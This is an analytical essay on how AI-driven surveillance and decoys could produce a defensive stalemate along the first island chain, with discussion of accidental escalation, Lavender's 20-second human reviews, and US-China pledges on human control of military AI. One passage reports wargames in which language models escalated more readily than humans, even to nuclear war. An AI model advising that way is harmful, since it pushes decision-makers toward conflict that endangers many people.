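A state deters an attack by convincing a rival that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. The Pentagon hoped that Replicator's cheap robots would increase the losses China expected. Layton's work on finding and hiding targets suggests that AI could have a broader effect by making anything that moves easy to find. This would put the side that has to move at a disadvantage, and in the Indo-Pacific that is usually the side trying to take territory.

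### Finding and fooling at sea

In his 2021 article, Layton applies "find and fool" to naval warfare. The defender's cheap sensors record how the sea normally looks and sounds, and AI can then detect changes much faster than people can. Layton's example is Ocean of Things, a project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to scatter small floats across the sea. Each float analyzes some of its data onboard, reports by satellite and lasts about a year. The floats cost about $500 each in orders of 50,000, or $25 million per order.

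Layton thinks that covering a whole ocean this way would be difficult, but that a detailed, nearly live model of smaller waters such as the South China Sea is already practical. A captain there would have to assume the enemy probably knew where the ship was.

The same software is easy to deceive because it copes badly with anything unfamiliar. Layton suggests sending several uncrewed boats out of port with a warship, each broadcasting the warship's electronic or acoustic signature, so that the enemy sees several identical warships. A fleet could also fill the area with drones and floats, so that the enemy can identify very little of what it detects. He imagines a battlefield with a thousand apparently valid targets, "only a few of which are real".

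If ten of those thousand were warships (an invented number), an attacker who couldn't tell them apart and fired at 200 would hit about two warships. Layton points out that missiles that miss take considerable time to replace.

Both attackers and defenders would use AI to find enemy forces and to fool the enemy about their own. A coastal defender would search for approaching ships and hide its missile launchers, while an attacker would search for the launchers and disguise its ships. Whether AI helps the defender therefore depends on whether finding improves faster than fooling, and Layton didn't claim in 2021 that it would. He suggested only that the naval maxim "attack effectively first" might become "defend effectively first". He meant that ships would have to survive enemy missiles, which is different from holding territory, so an American fleet sent to retake an island would also have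 to defend itself first.

### A stalemate along the first island chain

The claim about territory comes from *Artificial intelligence at war*, the 2024 essay in The Strategist that Layton probably wrote. The essay links the phrase "find-and-fool" to what seems to be his naval article. This is further evidence that he wrote the essay, but not proof.

Layton begins with Ukraine, where surveillance has made the battlefield almost transparent. For about 40 kilometres on either side of the front, movement is so dangerous that neither army can break through. Layton expects AI to deepen the deadlock, because a drone that can recognise a target on its own is much less vulnerable to jamming.

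Layton applies his analysis to the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Indonesia through Taiwan and Okinawa to Japan. Both sides would have kill webs, networks in which any sensor can direct any weapon. China would dominate the waters west of the chain, and the United States and its allies those to the east. The chain itself would become a "no man's land" that neither side could cross without "prohibitive losses".

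If neither side can advance, the side that is content with the present borders only has to stay where it is. Layton concludes that the balance "seems to have swung" towards defence. He thinks this helps status quo powers, including Australia, Singapore, Taiwan, India, Japan and South Korea. But he warns that China, which wants to change the territorial order, may be tempted to take land before anyone can react. Strong defences would then protect what it had taken.

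He doesn't treat the stalemate as permanent. Drawing on Ukraine, he lists four ways to break one:

- wearing the enemy down over a long war
- overwhelming a weakly defended area
- infiltrating small groups with heavy fire support
- exploiting a brief technological lead

Layton thinks these may become feasible as more AI-enabled weapons enter service. A long war of attrition would favour the side that can replace its losses faster, which is probably China at current production rates.

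In their book of the same year, Rossiter and Layton are more cautious. They call it "nonsensical" to label military robots offensive or defensive in advance, because robots can do so many jobs. Many would count as offensive under one common test, which classes a weapon as offensive if it combines mobility with firepower. The two views are compatible, since the essay is about how recent wars have gone and the book is about what robots are by nature. If AI favours defence, that is because of how armies currently use it, and they may find other uses.

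### Who defends Taiwan, and when

Before a landing, Taiwan is clearly the defender. China would have to send hundreds of ships across the strait, the kind of confined water where Layton expects surveillance to work well. AI should therefore make the crossing more dangerous and help deter it.

After a landing, China would have the defender's advantage on land, because Taiwan's army would have to attack to drive Chinese troops out. American reinforcements would have to approach through waters that Chinese missiles could reach. But China would still have to bring food, fuel and ammunition across the strait under fire.

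A state should therefore be most tempted to move first where its garrison would need little resupply. Kinmen, a small island group that Taiwan governs, is only a few kilometres from the Chinese mainland. China could take it without a long crossing, and Taiwan would find it very hard to take back.

A sudden seizure also depends on surprise, which better surveillance makes harder to achieve. Layton quotes William Williamson of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who predicts that observers will know to within hours or even minutes when a ship left port. An invasion fleet would therefore be hard to hide. Other governments might still detect it and spend days arguing about what to do, so the essay's warning is most convincing if the delay is political.

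Taiwan is also an odd choice for a list of countries that gain from the stalemate, because it lies in the middle of the no man's land. If ships can't pass without heavy losses, an island that imports nearly all its fuel is in serious trouble. The essay leaves out the possibility that China could blockade Taiwan without landing troops.

### From a land front to sea and air

In Ukraine, soldiers occupy the ground on both sides of the deadly zone, and an attacker has to get past them. At sea there are no such troops, so a no man's land would last only as long as the sensors and missiles that enforce it. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 40 kilometres in just over an hour and could cross the Taiwan Strait in about three and a half hours. Ships and aircraft can also withdraw, rearm and return from another direction.

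The two sides of the chain are also less alike than the essay implies. The seas to the west are fairly enclosed, while the east is open Pacific, where Layton's argument suggests that ships will be harder to track. American ships east of the chain might therefore be safer than Chinese ships west of it, although American air bases cannot move.

*Insights from recent large-scale long-range drone and missile attacks* (Layton, 2026), a short paper for the Australian air force, offers better evidence about long-range war. It covers Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025 and draws lessons for the Indo-Pacific. The paper never mentions AI. But Iran and Israel share no border, so their war resembles a Pacific war more closely than the fighting in Ukraine does.

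Layton's counts of Iran's ballistic missiles give these hit rates:

| Attack | Missiles launched | Missiles that hit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 120 | 9 | 8% |
| October 2024 | 200 | about 45 | 23% |
| June 2025 (12 days) | about 570 | 49, or 70 on a higher count | 9–12% |

In April 2024, Iran sent about 220 slow drones along with its missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, which gave Israel warning of the attack. In October, Iran sent no drones, used more accurate missiles and timed them to arrive close together. Thirty-two hit a single air base, Nevatim. In June 2025, Israel destroyed missiles in Iran before they could be launched, and Iran switched its targets from well-defended air bases to cities. Iran also launched about 1,100 drones during that war, and the defenders claimed to have stopped 99 per cent of them.

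In June 2025, Israel and the United States tried to intercept about 320 missiles and stopped 85 per cent of them. By Layton's figures, this took about 330 interceptors, or roughly 28 a day, and raised concerns about exhausting stockpiles. At that rate, a hypothetical stock of 1,000 interceptors would last about five weeks, or one week if the attacker fired five times as many missiles.

These attacks support the essay's view that defenders can hold, but also expose a gap in it. Missiles can cross the island chain even if ships cannot, and a stalemate could break when one side runs out of interceptors. Shelters and dispersal would help. Nevatim lost no aircraft, and only a handful of its hangars suffered damage. Layton attributes part of this to the poor accuracy of Iran's missiles, so the result is less reassuring against an enemy whose missiles can hit a particular hangar. AI that recognises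 targets is one way to build such missiles.

Layton notes that few countries have air defences as good as those that protected Israel. That leaves much of Southeast Asia exposed. Layton counts Singapore among the states that gain, but the island chain also includes the Philippines and part of Indonesia, whose waters could become a battlefield whichever side their governments preferred.

Layton suggests that Australian F-35 and F-18F fighters could use their modern radars to find drones for neighbours with older aircraft, much as American F-15Es did for British Typhoons in April 2024. This would help against drones but not against ballistic missiles. It would also create a political problem. Turillazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, describes how Australia is building AI into the systems that connect its surveillance, targeting and battle management.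 If a neighbour accepted targeting data from those systems in a crisis, China would probably see it as having taken a side.

### Machine speed and accidental war

The argument so far depends on leaders deciding whether to fight. Other analysts worry more about a war that nobody chose. One side's AI might mistake an exercise or a malfunction for an attack and respond within seconds, and the other side's AI might respond to that before anyone could intervene.

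In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, Ved Shinde retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba have autonomous weapons that will fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. If the Soviets know this, the decision to start a war is theirs alone, which might deter them more. But they might think the Americans are bluffing, and the weapons might fire by accident.

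The same trade-off applies to Taiwan. Weapons that fired automatically at an invasion fleet would remove the delay that tempts a revisionist power to move first, but they would also leave no time for anyone to notice a mistake.

Mistakes could be especially dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. AsiaOne's *US, China security experpts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a warning from American and Chinese experts in a dialogue between the two countries. They think that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

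Layton's ideas about deception could add to the danger. Decoys that imitate warships leaving port are useful in a war, but in a crisis the other side's AI might misidentify them as a fleet on its way to attack. He doesn't consider this in the naval article, where he treats deception simply as a way to survive.

Layton discusses machine speed elsewhere, but only briefly. Rossiter and Layton write that faster warfare may leave commanders little choice but to rely on intelligent machines, and that this raises concerns about stability in a nuclear crisis. They add that groups of uncrewed submarine hunters could in theory threaten the missile submarines that guarantee a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to launch their missiles early.

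In his other work, Layton mostly questions how fast AI-enabled wars would be. In the RUSI commentary, he suggests that their pace may be closer to today's than people expect, because so many different AI systems will be interacting. This is a reason to doubt that whole wars will run at machine speed, but a single fast mistake could still cause an accident. In the naval article, he expects ships to let their defences fire without human approval when many missiles, or very fast ones, are incoming. He presents this as a practical necessity and does not discuss false alarms. In the 2024 essay, he mentions a possible "hyperwar" with China but does not discuss accidental escalation.

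### How much a human check is worth

The essay focuses more on what AI does to the people who use it. Its main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press reports, identified 37,000 people linked to Hamas at the start of the war in Gaza. Israel's military has disputed parts of this reporting. According to the essay, Lavender was first meant to gather long-term intelligence but was soon used to find individuals to attack. Ordinary fighters were easier to locate than commanders, so they made up most of the targets, and the system's strengths began to shape Israel's strategy.

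People reviewed Lavender's recommendations, but often spent only 20 seconds on each. If every review had been that short, one analyst working eight hours a day could have got through all 37,000 names in 26 days. The essay identifies two biases here: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement, and action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. It contrasts Lavender with GIS Arta, a Ukrainian system that shows its users a combined picture of the battlefield and lets them choose the targets.

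In a crisis over Taiwan, these biases could be more dangerous than a fully autonomous weapon, because everyone would believe that a person was in control. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) describes wargames in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more likely than humans to escalate, even to nuclear war. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But if an adviser of any kind tends to favour escalation, a 20-second review of its advice is unlikely to correct that bias.

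### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their talks on AI became more frequent in 2026. In May the two presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The presidents met at the White House in September. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the official accounts of that meeting. The American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control".

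Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

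Bessent also described the agreement more broadly, saying that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. Unlike a rule that covers only major operations, this version would cover a patrol drone that fires on a coastguard ship, which could start a war. But human involvement is a low standard, since Lavender's 20-second reviews would have met it.

The incident channel may be more useful, because a government could use it to explain that a machine had malfunctioned. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less secretive and helps them communicate. Unlike arms control, it has no means of enforcement or verification. The other side would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe the explanation.

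Wider agreements look unlikely for now. The United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, also thinks a global treaty is unrealistic in the present climate. He would like the two countries to discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, according to Yang (2026), *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. Each government would then need a way to tell whether the other had crossed a threshold.
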